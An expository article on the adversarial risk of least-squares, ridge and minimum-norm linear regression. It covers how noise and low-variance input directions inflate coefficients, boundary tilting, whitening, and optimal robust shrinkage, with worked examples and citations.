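# Adversarial sensitivity of least-squares, ridge and minimum-norm predictors along low-variance input directions

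## Linear prediction, low-variance directions and worst-case error

Linear regression predicts one number from a list of others. Given $d$ inputs $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, the predictor multiplies each input $x_i$ by a coefficient $w_i$ and adds the products to get $x^\top w = x_1 w_1 + \dots + x_d w_d$. A statistician chooses the coefficients using $n$ training examples, each with its correct output, called a label, and usually judges the result by its average squared error on new examples. Adversarial sensitivity instead measures how wrong the prediction can get when someone moves the input a short distance in the most damaging direction.

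A predictor can have a tiny average error and still be very sensitive to changes in its input, usually along directions in which the training inputs barely vary. The data contain little evidence about the right coefficient along such a direction, and a wrong one adds almost no error on ordinary inputs, so it goes unnoticed until an input moves in that direction.

Interest in adversarial sensitivity grew out of work on neural networks, where tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can change its classification. Linear models are far simpler, but they share some odd behaviors with large networks, and one can write down their worst-case error exactly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) reproduces several of these behaviors in linear regression, including "double descent", where the error on new data falls a second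 time as the model grows past the size at which it can fit every training label.

### The model and three ways of fitting it

The standard model assumes that labels come from a true linear relation plus noise:

$$y = x^\top w^* + \xi .$$

Here $w^*$ is the vector of true coefficients and $\xi$ is label noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent of the input. The inputs have mean zero and $d \times d$ covariance matrix $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$. Its perpendicular eigenvectors $v_1, \dots, v_d$ are called the principal directions, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the inputs along $v_i$. A low-variance direction is one with a small or zero $\lambda_i$. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the outermost pixels are blank in every image, so the inputs have zero variance along any direction that involves only those pixels. A subscript $i$ on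 a coefficient vector means its component along $v_i$.

Stack the training inputs as the rows of a matrix $X$ and the labels in a vector $y$. Least squares picks the coefficients with the smallest squared error on the training set. When $X^\top X$ is invertible, which requires at least as many examples as inputs, the solution is

$$\hat w = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

Least squares cares about fit and nothing else, so it will accept an enormous coefficient for a minute gain in fit.

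Ridge regression adds a charge for length. It minimizes $\frac{1}{n}\|y - Xw\|_2^2 + \mu \|w\|_2^2$, where $\mu > 0$ is the penalty, and gives

$$\hat w_\mu = (X^\top X + n\mu I)^{-1} X^\top y .$$

(Some authors leave out the $1/n$, which rescales $\mu$ by a factor of $n$.) Along a principal direction of the training sample with sample variance $\hat\lambda_i$, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by $\hat\lambda_i / (\hat\lambda_i + \mu)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, ridge keeps 99% of the coefficient along a direction of variance 1 and 1% along a direction of variance 0.0001.

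With more coefficients than examples the problem is overparameterized. Many coefficient vectors then typically fit every label exactly, noise included, which is called interpolation. The minimum-norm interpolator is the shortest of them:

$$\hat w_0 = \arg\min_w \|w\|_2 \ \text{ subject to } Xw = y, \qquad \hat w_0 = X^\top (X X^\top)^{-1} y ,$$

where the closed form assumes that the rows of $X$ are linearly independent. It is the limit of ridge regression as $\mu$ goes to zero and also, as Hastie and colleagues point out, the place where gradient descent on the squared error ends up, provided it starts from zero. At least $d - n$ directions have no variation at all in the training sample, even if the population varies along them, and the minimum-norm rule sets the coefficient in each to zero.

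### The worst case at a single point

Standard risk is the expected squared error on a fresh, unperturbed example. With the label noise counted, it is

$$R(\hat w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(y - x^\top \hat w)^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \sum_i \lambda_i (\hat w_i - w^*_i)^2 .$$

Adversarial risk is the same expectation after an attacker has added to each test input a perturbation $\Delta$ of size at most $\varepsilon$, the budget, chosen to make the error as large as possible:

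$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y - (x + \Delta)^\top \hat w\big)^2\Big] .$$

For most predictors that inner maximum is hard to compute. For a linear one it takes a few lines. Write $r = y - x^\top \hat w$ for the error before the attack. After it, the error is $r - \Delta^\top \hat w$, so the whole perturbation, however many coordinates it has, matters only through the single number $s = \Delta^\top \hat w$. How large can $s$ be? The dual norm answers exactly that: $\|\hat w\|_*$ is the largest value of $\Delta^\top \hat w$ over perturbations of size one. So $s$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$ and $+\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$. To make $(r - s)^2$ as large as possible, the attacker gives $s$ the opposite sign to $r$ and goes to the end of the range:

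$$\max_{\|\Delta\| \le \varepsilon} \big(y - (x+\Delta)^\top \hat w\big)^2 = \big(|r| + \varepsilon \|\hat w\|_*\big)^2 .$$

*Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) proves this identity using Hölder's inequality, without assumptions about the data distribution. Work in this area still relies on it. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026) averages the identity over training examples and extends it to attackers who can divide their budget unevenly among those examples.

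The dual norm depends on how the attack is measured. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while for attacks that may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients (*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, 2023). The best Euclidean attack is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat w$ or directly against it. The best per-coordinate attack moves every coordinate by the full $\varepsilon$, up or down according to the sign of its coefficient. The two attacks can differ greatly in strength. For example, a hundred coefficients of 0.1 each have Euclidean norm 1, but their absolute values sum to 10.

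### From one point to the average

Expanding the square and averaging over test examples gives

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w) = R(\hat w) + 2\varepsilon \|\hat w\|_* \, \mathbb{E}|r| + \varepsilon^2 \|\hat w\|_*^2 .$$

The middle term is never negative, so dropping it gives a lower bound. And since $2ab \le a^2 + b^2$ for any two numbers, the middle term is never larger than the other two together. Hence

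$$R(\hat w) + \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_*^2 \;\le\; R_\varepsilon(\hat w) \;\le\; 2\big(R(\hat w) + \varepsilon^2 \|\hat w\|_*^2\big) .$$

The standard risk of a fitting method and the size of its coefficients therefore determine its adversarial risk to within a factor of two, and both quantities have a large literature. Ribeiro and Schön build their analysis on these bounds, and *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (Hao and Zhang, 2024) uses them for Euclidean attacks. The bounds also imply that, among predictors with small standard risk, only those with a large $\varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$ can have a large adversarial risk.

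If the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, the bounds become an equality. The error $r$ is then itself Gaussian with mean zero and variance $R(\hat w)$, and the average absolute value of such a variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$ times its standard deviation. Substituting,

$$R_\varepsilon(\hat w) = R(\hat w) + 2\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \varepsilon \|\hat w\|_* \sqrt{R(\hat w)} + \varepsilon^2 \|\hat w\|_*^2 .$$

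Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived this formula for Euclidean attacks on inputs with equal variance in every direction. Xing, Zhang and Cheng (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression*, allow a general covariance matrix, and Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, also allow any attack norm. In the Gaussian case the factor of two falls to about 1.80, which is reached when $\sqrt{R(\hat w)} = \varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*$. Scetbon and Dohmatob also show that the simpler expression $(\sqrt{R(\hat w)} + \varepsilon\|\hat w\|_*)^2$ overestimates the true value by at most a factor of 1.1124.

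### Why low-variance directions matter

Now put the two ingredients side by side for a Euclidean attacker. Let $e_i = \hat w_i - w^*_i$ be the coefficient error along the $i$-th principal direction. Then

$$R(\hat w) - \sigma^2 = \sum_i \lambda_i e_i^2, \qquad \varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2 = \varepsilon^2 \sum_i \hat w_i^2 .$$

The left-hand sum weights its terms by the variances, while the right-hand sum does not. A coefficient error in a direction with $\lambda_i = 0.0001$ adds one ten-thousandth as much to the average squared error as the same coefficient error in a direction of variance 1, yet the attacker can exploit the coefficient fully in both directions.

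Consider an example with two principal directions, where the variances are 1 and 0.0001, the true coefficients are $w^* = (1, 0)$, and the fit returns $\hat w = (1, 3)$. The error of 3 in the low-variance direction adds only $0.0001 \times 9 = 0.0009$ to standard risk. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, and error measured against the true function to exclude noise, the Gaussian formula gives an adversarial risk of about 0.116, compared with 0.01 for the true coefficients.

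Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, described the same effect in classifiers as tilting the decision boundary along a low-variance direction. In one of their cases, the data have variance 1 along one direction and $10^{-6}$ along another. The tilt raises the coefficient on the low-variance direction from about 0.16 to about 6.3 times the coefficient on the other, but changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points. *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations* (2018) reports tilting a classifier of MNIST threes and sevens deliberately. Adding weight along the last principal component made the classifier steadily easier to fool while leaving its performance on natural images unchanged.

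Part of the explanation is that the budget is an absolute length, the same in all directions, so a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $v_i$ covers $\varepsilon/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$ standard deviations of the data. In the two-direction example, the budget of 0.1 is about a tenth of a typical input's length, which is modest by the usual convention. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in their second paper with the main title *Robust Linear Regression*, call an attack small when its budget is much smaller than the average length of an input. But most of the best attack's length is in the flat direction, where it moves the input 9.5 standard deviations from the mean. Such an input would practically never occur in the data, so no ordinary test set would expose the problem.

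If the attacker's budget were measured in standard deviations instead, the asymmetry would vanish. The relevant norm would be $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i \hat w_i^2}$, and the coefficients $(1, 3)$ would be at most 0.05% more vulnerable than $(1, 0)$. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) makes this point for classification between two Gaussian clouds, attributing vulnerability to the mismatch between the attacker's Euclidean distance and the distance defined by the data's covariance. For a fixed total variance, vulnerability in that model is smallest when the variance is equal in all directions. Vulnerability also depends on the units of the inputs, because rescaling an input changes its variance but not the attacker's budget.

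### Where a large coefficient comes from

Coefficients can be large for three quite different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason, even though the identity for the worst case depends only on their size.

Sometimes the true relation uses a low-variance direction, because a quantity can vary very little and still predict the label well. There is decent evidence that this happens in image data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* describes an experiment that perturbed images slightly so that a standard classifier assigned them to a chosen class, relabelled them with that class, and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, the new labels looked wrong. The new classifier still reached 63.3% accuracy on the original test images of CIFAR-10, a ten-class collection, when the chosen classes were random. It reached 43.7% when they followed a fixed permutation,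 so that the cues a person would use pointed to the wrong class. To reach these accuracies, the new classifier must have learned from brittle patterns that carried real information about the class.

In regression, a true coefficient of this kind sets up a genuine conflict between accuracy and robustness. Scetbon and Dohmatob show that the true coefficients minimize adversarial risk against Euclidean attacks, with the true function as target, only up to the budget

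$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\; \frac{\|w^*\|_2}{\sqrt{\sum_i (w^*_i)^2/\lambda_i}} .$$

In the two-direction example, that threshold is about 0.80 when $w^* = (1, 0)$ and about 0.011 when $w^* = (1, 1)$. Beyond the threshold, some other choice of coefficients does better against the attacker than $w^*$, so knowing $w^*$ exactly would not be a reason to use it.

Label noise is the second source. Ribeiro and Schön split the least-squares or minimum-norm solution into the part it would have had with noiseless labels and a part due to the noise. The noiseless part is a projection of $w^*$ onto the directions that the training inputs span, so it can never be longer than $w^*$ itself. The noise part adds on average

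$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} \sum_{i:\,\hat\lambda_i > 0} \frac{1}{\hat\lambda_i}$$

to the squared length, and the small sample variances are in the denominator. With $n = 1{,}000$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, noise gives the coefficient a standard deviation of about 0.03 in a direction of sample variance 1 and about 3.2 in a direction of sample variance 0.0001. The spurious coefficient of 3 in the example above was therefore nothing unusual. When the sample variances are close to the population ones, both directions add the same $\sigma^2/n = 0.001$ to standard risk, so average error gives no hint of which one is dangerous.

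Tanay and Griffin found a similar effect in a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between two classes. They replaced 5% of the images in a toy problem with random ones. A regularized fit left the weights about 3 degrees from the line joining the two class averages. An unregularized fit, which reduced the training error to zero, left them about 87 degrees from that line and produced strong adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin corrupted images rather than labels, but the mechanism looks much the same, in that the classifier separated the corrupted examples along directions that were useless for classifying new data.

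Finally, a large coefficient can be left over from the starting weights. The gradient of the training error is a combination of the training inputs, so gradient descent never changes the coefficients in a direction where all of those inputs are zero. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2018) works this out for a classification problem in which only $k$ of $d$ coordinates vary within each class, and only those $k$ matter for the label. Gradient descent from random Gaussian weights reached the best possible standard accuracy, but with high probability an attacker could fool the resulting classifier on at least 95% of inputs. The change needed per coordinate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d-k}$ as the number of unused coordinates grows. Neither the true relation nor the noise causes the large coefficients here, and ridge regression and the minimum-norm rule would both have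 set them to zero.

### What counts as the right answer

Papers define adversarial risk differently, and *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) says that no definition is universally agreed on. In linear regression, the definitions most often differ in the target against which they compare the attacked prediction. Javanmard and colleagues, Ribeiro and Schön, and Dohmatob and Scetbon use the noisy label $y$. Hao and Zhang use the true function $x^\top w^*$, as do Scetbon and Dohmatob in their other paper. Xing and colleagues define both, calling the true-function version "adversarial risk" and the noisy-label version "adversarial prediction risk".

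The formulas above apply to either target, as long as $R(\hat w)$ includes $\sigma^2$ for the label and omits it for the true function. But the choice of target can greatly change how two predictors compare. Against the true function, the coefficients $(1, 3)$ in the running example have 11.6 times the adversarial risk of the true coefficients. Against labels with $\sigma^2 = 1$, the two risks are about 1.61 and 1.17, a ratio of less than 1.4. The absolute gap is wider against labels, about 0.44 instead of 0.11, because the attacker can add to the errors that noise has already caused.

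A deeper disagreement is whether the target should change with the input. All the definitions so far fix it at its value for the original $x$, which is why even the true coefficients have positive adversarial risk. Suggala and colleagues object that a perturbation may change the correct answer, in which case the prediction should change too. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) compares definitions for classifiers, including one that judges the prediction by the truth at the perturbed point. Applied to noiseless linear regression, that definition replaces $\|\hat w\|_*$ in the worst-case identity with $\|\hat w - w^*\|_*$. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, keep the target fixed but allow only perturbations that leave the true output unchanged. The choice between a fixed and a moving target makes little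 difference for a spurious coefficient in a flat direction. In the running example, $\|\hat w\|_2$ is 3.16 and $\|\hat w - w^*\|_2$ is 3. The choice matters a great deal when the true relation depends on the flat direction, because a predictor with exactly the right coefficients then counts as fragile under a fixed target and as perfect under a moving one.

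## Least squares and ridge regression with more data than features

With more examples than inputs, least squares has a single solution, and that solution is right on average. The trouble is how far one particular training set can throw it off. Putting $y = Xw^* + \xi$ into the least-squares formula, where $\xi$ now stands for the whole list of $n$ label errors, gives

$$\hat w = w^* + (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top \xi .$$

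For fixed inputs the second term has mean zero and covariance $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$. Since $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the sample covariance matrix, the coefficient along a direction of sample variance $\hat\lambda_i$ has noise variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat w_i) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\hat\lambda_i} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i} .$$

The approximation is good when $n$ is much larger than $d$. For Gaussian features, the exact variance, averaged over training sets, is $\sigma^2/((n-d-1)\lambda_i)$. This is about $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the approximation, or twice as large when there are half as many features as examples. Adding features increases the variance of every coefficient by the same factor, so the noisiest coefficients are always those with the smallest $\lambda_i$. *Maximum Likelihood Ridge Regression* (2022) names the components with small eigenvalues as the prime candidates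 for shrinkage.

### How ridge caps the noise

Ridge regression, which Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, traces to Hoerl and Kennard in 1970, adds $n\mu$ to every eigenvalue of $X^\top X$ before inverting it. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents this as a matter of numerical stability, since the inversion then works even if some eigenvalues are zero. The statistical effect is easiest to see one direction at a time. The shrinkage factor $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\mu)$ applies to the noise as well as the signal, so ridge multiplies the noise variance by its square:

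$$\mathbb{E}[\hat w_{\mu,i}] = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}\, w^*_i, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(\hat w_{\mu,i}) = \left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\mu}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i} = \frac{\sigma^2 \lambda_i}{n(\lambda_i+\mu)^2} .$$

(These are Hastie's bias and variance formulas with his penalty written as $n\mu$ and the sample variances replaced by the population ones.)

As $\lambda_i$ falls towards zero, the least-squares variance grows without limit. The ridge variance does not. The derivative of $\lambda/(\lambda+\mu)^2$ is $(\mu-\lambda)/(\lambda+\mu)^3$, so the variance rises until $\lambda_i = \mu$ and then falls again. At the peak it equals

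$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4n\mu} ,$$

and no direction, however flat, can have a noisier coefficient than that. Over all $d$ directions, noise adds at most $\gamma\sigma^2/(4\mu)$ to the squared length of $\hat w$. With $n = 1{,}000$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\mu = 0.01$, the noise looks like this:

| Variance of the direction | Share of the coefficient that ridge keeps | Standard deviation, least squares | Standard deviation, ridge |
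|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.10 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 9% | 1.0 | 0.091 |
| 0.0001 | 1% | 3.16 | 0.031 |

Hastie gives another explanation of why this works. If we copy each training example many times, add independent random noise of variance $\mu$ to every coordinate of each copy, and leave the labels unchanged, least squares on the enlarged data is approximately ridge regression with penalty $\mu$. The noise increases the variance in every direction. With $\mu = 0.01$, a direction of variance 0.0001 has variance 0.0101 after the noise is added, so a large coefficient there would produce visible errors on the enlarged training set.

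When $d$ exceeds $n$, ridge departs substantially from the minimum-norm solution only in directions with small eigenvalues, as *Double Descent* (2024) notes.

### A two-feature example

In a problem with only the two directions in the first and last rows of the table, and true coefficients $w^* = (1, 0)$, least squares adds a total of 0.0020 to standard risk, not counting the label noise. Ridge adds about 0.0011: 0.00098 from noise in the first direction, 0.0001 from shrinking a coefficient that should be 1, and almost nothing from the second direction.

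The two fits are hard to tell apart on test data. Their standard risks, including label noise, are 1.0020 and 1.0011. By a rough calculation, a paired comparison would need 20,000 test examples to detect the gap reliably, 20 times the size of the training set.

The expected squared length of the coefficients is 11.0 for least squares and 0.98 for ridge. For Gaussian inputs, an attack budget of 0.1 and errors measured against the true function, the average adversarial risk is between 0.112 and 0.136 for least squares and between 0.011 and 0.016 for ridge. The true coefficients have a risk of 0.010, so ridge removes most of the avoidable risk.

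Suppose the truth is $w^* = (1, 1)$, so the low-variance input also affects the label. Ridge with the same penalty keeps only 1% of the second coefficient, but its standard risk without label noise is about 0.0012, lower than the 0.0020 of least squares. With a thousand examples, a coefficient of 1 cannot be reliably distinguished from 0, because the least-squares estimate has a standard deviation of 3.16. Reducing it to 0.1 would take a million examples.

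In a single direction, the penalty that minimizes the expected squared error of the ridge coefficient is $\mu = \sigma^2/(n (w^*_i)^2)$, which does not depend on $\lambda_i$ and shrinks as the data grow. With a million examples and $w^* = (1,1)$, this penalty is $10^{-6}$, and ridge keeps 99% of the coefficient in the low-variance direction. More data make the estimate of that coefficient more reliable, but they do not make the predictor less sensitive to adversarial perturbations in that direction.

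### Boundary tilting

The connection between weak regularization and fragile low-variance directions goes back to work on classifiers. Tanay and Griffin disputed the then-standard explanation of adversarial examples, put forward by Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014, that a linear function of very many inputs is vulnerable because many tiny changes add up to a large one. They replied that the function's ordinary output also grows with the number of inputs, so the ratio of the change to the output stays the same. They enlarged MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which gave more than 50 times as many inputs. A linear classifier of threes and sevens had the same 2.7% error rate at both sizes, and the perturbations that fooled it were no harder to see on the larger images.

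As an alternative, they proposed the tilting of the decision boundary described earlier. To test the role of regularization, they trained linear support vector machines on the threes and sevens at seven regularization strengths and measured the angle between each weight vector and the line joining the two class averages. The angle rose from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularization to about 83 degrees with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate strength. Below that strength, training error approached zero, test error rose, and the weights moved into low-variance components. Components with no variance got no weight, since tilting along them cannot improve the fit.

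The regression formulas predict much the same pattern, but label noise produces a large coefficient in a low-variance direction even when the fit is as accurate as $n$ examples allow. Tanay and Griffin's most fragile classifiers, by contrast, were visibly overfitted.

Tanay and Griffin's most useful warning is that preprocessing can leave an accurate classifier very easy to fool. They repeated the experiment after whitening the images (rescaling the principal components to equal variance) and tuned the regularization for accuracy. The classifier reached a 1.5% error rate, but in pixel space its weight vector was almost exactly perpendicular to the line between the class averages, and changes of order $10^{-18}$ were enough to fool it. Rounding errors had left a trace of variance in components that should have had none, and whitening amplified it. Rescaling each pixel separately gave a 1.2%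 error rate and an angle of about 86 degrees between the weight vector and that line.

Ridge regression has the same weakness, and here one can see exactly why. Whitening replaces $x_i$ by $x_i/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$, so the coefficient becomes $\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,w_i$ and every direction has variance 1. Ridge then multiplies all coefficients by the same factor, $1/(1+\mu)$. Back in the original units the noise variance is

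$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda_i(1+\mu)^2} ,$$

and the cap has gone. In the two-feature example the standard deviation in the flat direction would be 3.13 instead of 0.03. Many people standardize inputs before fitting ridge as a matter of routine, and for uncorrelated inputs standardizing is the same thing as whitening. It is harmless for average error but removes the protection against an attacker who works in the original units.

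Tanay and Griffin conjectured that adversarial examples in deep networks also come from overfitting, through some nonlinear version of tilting. They had no experiment on deep networks to support this, and conceded that nobody knew how to regularize such networks effectively, or whether it was possible. Later surveys treated their account as one of several possible explanations. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) lists it alongside explanations based on the uncertainty of network predictions and on decision boundaries that stop moving once training images are correctly classified. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) presents it mainly as a rejection of the linear explanation. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) built on it, conjecturing that adversarial training removes the tilt along low-variance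 directions and that this is why the gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people.

The conjecture's claim about overfitting has held up less well than its geometry. The relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 described earlier showed that brittle patterns can carry real information about the class. Regularization that targets noise does not solve that problem, because the fragile coefficient is part of the true relation.

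### The best predictor when nothing needs estimating

To isolate that problem, suppose the covariance and the true coefficients are both known, so that label noise no longer matters. Xing and colleagues worked out which coefficients then minimize adversarial risk against Euclidean attacks when the inputs are Gaussian and the target is the true function.

Write $c = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, let $A = \sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i (w_i - w^*_i)^2}$ be the typical size of the prediction error before the attack, and let $B = \|w\|_2$. The Gaussian formula for adversarial risk then reads $A^2 + 2c\varepsilon AB + \varepsilon^2 B^2$. Setting its derivative with respect to $w_i$ to zero gives

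$$\Big(1 + c\varepsilon \frac{B}{A}\Big)\lambda_i (w_i - w^*_i) + \Big(\varepsilon^2 + c\varepsilon\frac{A}{B}\Big) w_i = 0 ,$$

and solving for $w_i$,

$$w_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \mu}\, w^*_i \qquad\text{with}\qquad \mu = \frac{\varepsilon^2 + c\varepsilon A/B}{1 + c\varepsilon B/A} .$$

This is the ridge shrinkage factor again. The attacker's budget has taken the place of label noise as the reason for shrinking, but the best response has the same form, and low-variance directions still lose the most. Since $A$ and $B$ depend on $w$, the equation for $\mu$ has to be solved numerically. Xing and colleagues prove that it has exactly one solution when the budget lies between two thresholds. Above the upper one,

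$$\varepsilon \ge \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\;\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i^2 (w^*_i)^2}}{\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i (w^*_i)^2}} ,$$

the best predictor ignores its inputs and always returns zero. Below the lower one, no shrinkage helps and the true coefficients are optimal.

The lower threshold comes from a kink in the risk at $w = w^*$. Move a small distance $t$ away from the truth in some direction $u$. The standard risk changes only in proportion to $t^2$, so to first order the change in adversarial risk is

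$$2t\varepsilon\Big( c\,\|w^*\|_2 \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2} \;+\; \varepsilon\, u^\top w^* \Big) .$$

The first term is the increase in risk from being slightly inaccurate while under attack. The second is negative when the move shortens the coefficient vector, because the predictor becomes less sensitive. The true coefficients $w^*$ are optimal if, for every $u$, the first term is at least as large as any reduction from the second. (Checking small moves is enough, because adversarial risk is a convex function of the coefficients.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the largest possible ratio of $|u^\top w^*|$ to $\sqrt{\sum_i \lambda_i u_i^2}$ is $\sqrt{\sum_i (w^*_i)^2/\lambda_i}$. Therefore $w^*$ is optimal up to a budget of $c\,\|w^*\|_2$ divided by this maximum, which is the threshold of Scetbon and Dohmatob given earlier. The ratio is largest when $u_i$ is proportional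 to $w^*_i/\lambda_i$, so the first change to $w^*$ that lowers adversarial risk is almost entirely a cut to the coefficients in flat directions.

If the true relation uses a single direction, the two thresholds are 0.80 and 1.25 standard deviations of the input along it. Within this narrow range, the best predictor goes from keeping the full coefficient to dropping it entirely. With several directions, the lowest-variance direction that the true relation uses can largely determine the lower threshold. This is why that threshold drops from 0.80 to 0.011 in the two-feature example once the true relation uses the low-variance direction.

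At a budget of 0.1, the coefficients $(1,1)$ are correct but a poor choice, with an adversarial risk of 0.0200. The optimal penalty, $\mu \approx 0.0011$, keeps 99.9% of the first coefficient and about 8% of the second, and lowers the adversarial risk to 0.0116. Dropping the second input gives 0.0117. Standard risk without label noise rises from zero to only about 0.0001. This increase would be large if the low-variance direction carried most of the predictive signal.

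### Estimating the robust predictor from data

In practice neither $w^*$ nor $\Sigma$ is known. Xing and colleagues propose estimating both by ordinary methods, then applying the optimal shrinkage as if the estimates were exact. If the first stage uses least squares and the sample covariance, the result is algebraically the same as ridge regression. The method adds a way to choose the penalty from the budget.

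Its gap to the best possible adversarial risk vanishes, relative to the total variance of the labels, as $(d \log n)/n$ goes to zero. The mean squared distance between the estimated and the optimal coefficients is of order $d/n$, and no method can beat that order without further assumptions such as sparsity. Robust estimation is harder than ordinary estimation because the robust predictor depends on $\Sigma$ as well as $w^*$. With noiseless labels, least squares recovers $w^*$ exactly, but $\Sigma$ still has to be estimated from a finite sample. Extra unlabeled inputs help estimate $\Sigma$.

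Xing and colleagues assume that the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$ stays away from zero, so their theory covers flat directions only if $n$ is large enough to estimate coefficients along them. At smaller $n$, their result for small budgets can mislead. Below the lower threshold, the two-stage estimator behaves like its first stage once $n$ is large enough, which for $w^* = (1,0)$ and a budget of 0.1 would mean plain least squares. With 1,000 examples, however, it is still far from least squares. A typical least-squares fit is $(1, 3.16)$. The method treats 3.16 as the true coefficient, computes a threshold of 0.008 instead of 0.80, and cuts the second coefficient to about 0.09. This shrinkage is right here because the true coefficient is zero, but the method would shrink a true coefficient of 3.16 in the same way. By the same calculation, it would take about 1.6 million examples before the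 second coefficient of a typical fit was small enough for the method to leave least squares unchanged.

Estimating from a finite sample still raises adversarial risk considerably. In a simulation with 300 examples, 50 inputs and a known covariance, the best possible adversarial risk at a budget of 0.5 was 0.25. The two-stage estimator averaged 0.85 when it started from least squares and 0.63 when it started from the lasso, a method that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients and sets some of them to zero. Always predicting zero would give a risk of 1.00. At a budget of 0.8, the lasso no longer had an advantage.

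### Any covariance and any attack norm

The optimal penalty of Xing and colleagues is awkward to use, since it depends on unknown quantities through an equation with no closed solution. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, the published version of their second *Robust Linear Regression* paper, replace it with something much simpler. Choose

$$\arg\min_w \; \sum_i \lambda_i (w_i - w^*_i)^2 + \varepsilon^2 \|w\|_*^2 ,$$

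where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm of whatever norm limits the attack. Up to a constant factor, no linear predictor has a lower adversarial risk, whatever the covariance. For Euclidean attacks this is ridge with $\mu = \varepsilon^2$.

For Gaussian inputs, adversarial risk is at least the quantity being minimized plus $\sigma^2$, and at most 1.80 times that sum. The minimizer of this simpler quantity therefore has an adversarial risk at most 1.80 times the optimum. The gap is often much smaller. In the $(1,1)$ example with a budget of 0.1, the penalty $\varepsilon^2 = 0.01$ gives an adversarial risk of 0.0122, which is 5% above the optimum.

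The same penalty also deals neatly with label noise, although Dohmatob and Scetbon leave the effects of finite samples aside. With $\mu = \varepsilon^2$, the noise in direction $i$ adds

$$(\lambda_i + \varepsilon^2)\,\frac{\sigma^2\lambda_i}{n(\lambda_i+\varepsilon^2)^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\varepsilon^2}$$

to the sum of standard risk and $\varepsilon^2\|\hat w\|_2^2$. That is never more than $\sigma^2/n$, which is what least squares adds to standard risk alone. For least squares the corresponding sum is $\sigma^2/n + \varepsilon^2\sigma^2/(n\lambda_i)$, and it has no limit as $\lambda_i$ falls.

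For per-coordinate attacks, the penalty is the squared sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the solution looks more like the lasso than ridge. Scetbon and Dohmatob show, in a closely related case with uncorrelated inputs, that the best predictor moves each coefficient towards zero by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon/\lambda_i$, or sets it to zero if it is smaller than that amount. This amount is 10,000 times larger for an input with one ten-thousandth of the variance. They also show that stopping gradient descent early can replace the ridge penalty against Euclidean attacks.

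Dohmatob and Scetbon show that, again up to constants, the best tradeoffs between accuracy and robustness come from the same minimization with a penalty between 0 and $\varepsilon^2$. Whether robustness requires a large loss of accuracy depends on how quickly the true coefficients shrink along the lower-variance directions. They study variances that fall like $k^{-\beta}$, with $\beta > 1$, and squared true coefficients that fall like $k^{-\delta}$, where $k$ numbers the directions from the largest variance down. If $\delta > 1$, the length of $w^*$ stays bounded as features are added, and $w^*$ is robust to within a constant factor. If $\delta \le 1$, the length grows without limit even though the predictive signal stays bounded, and accurate predictors are fragile.

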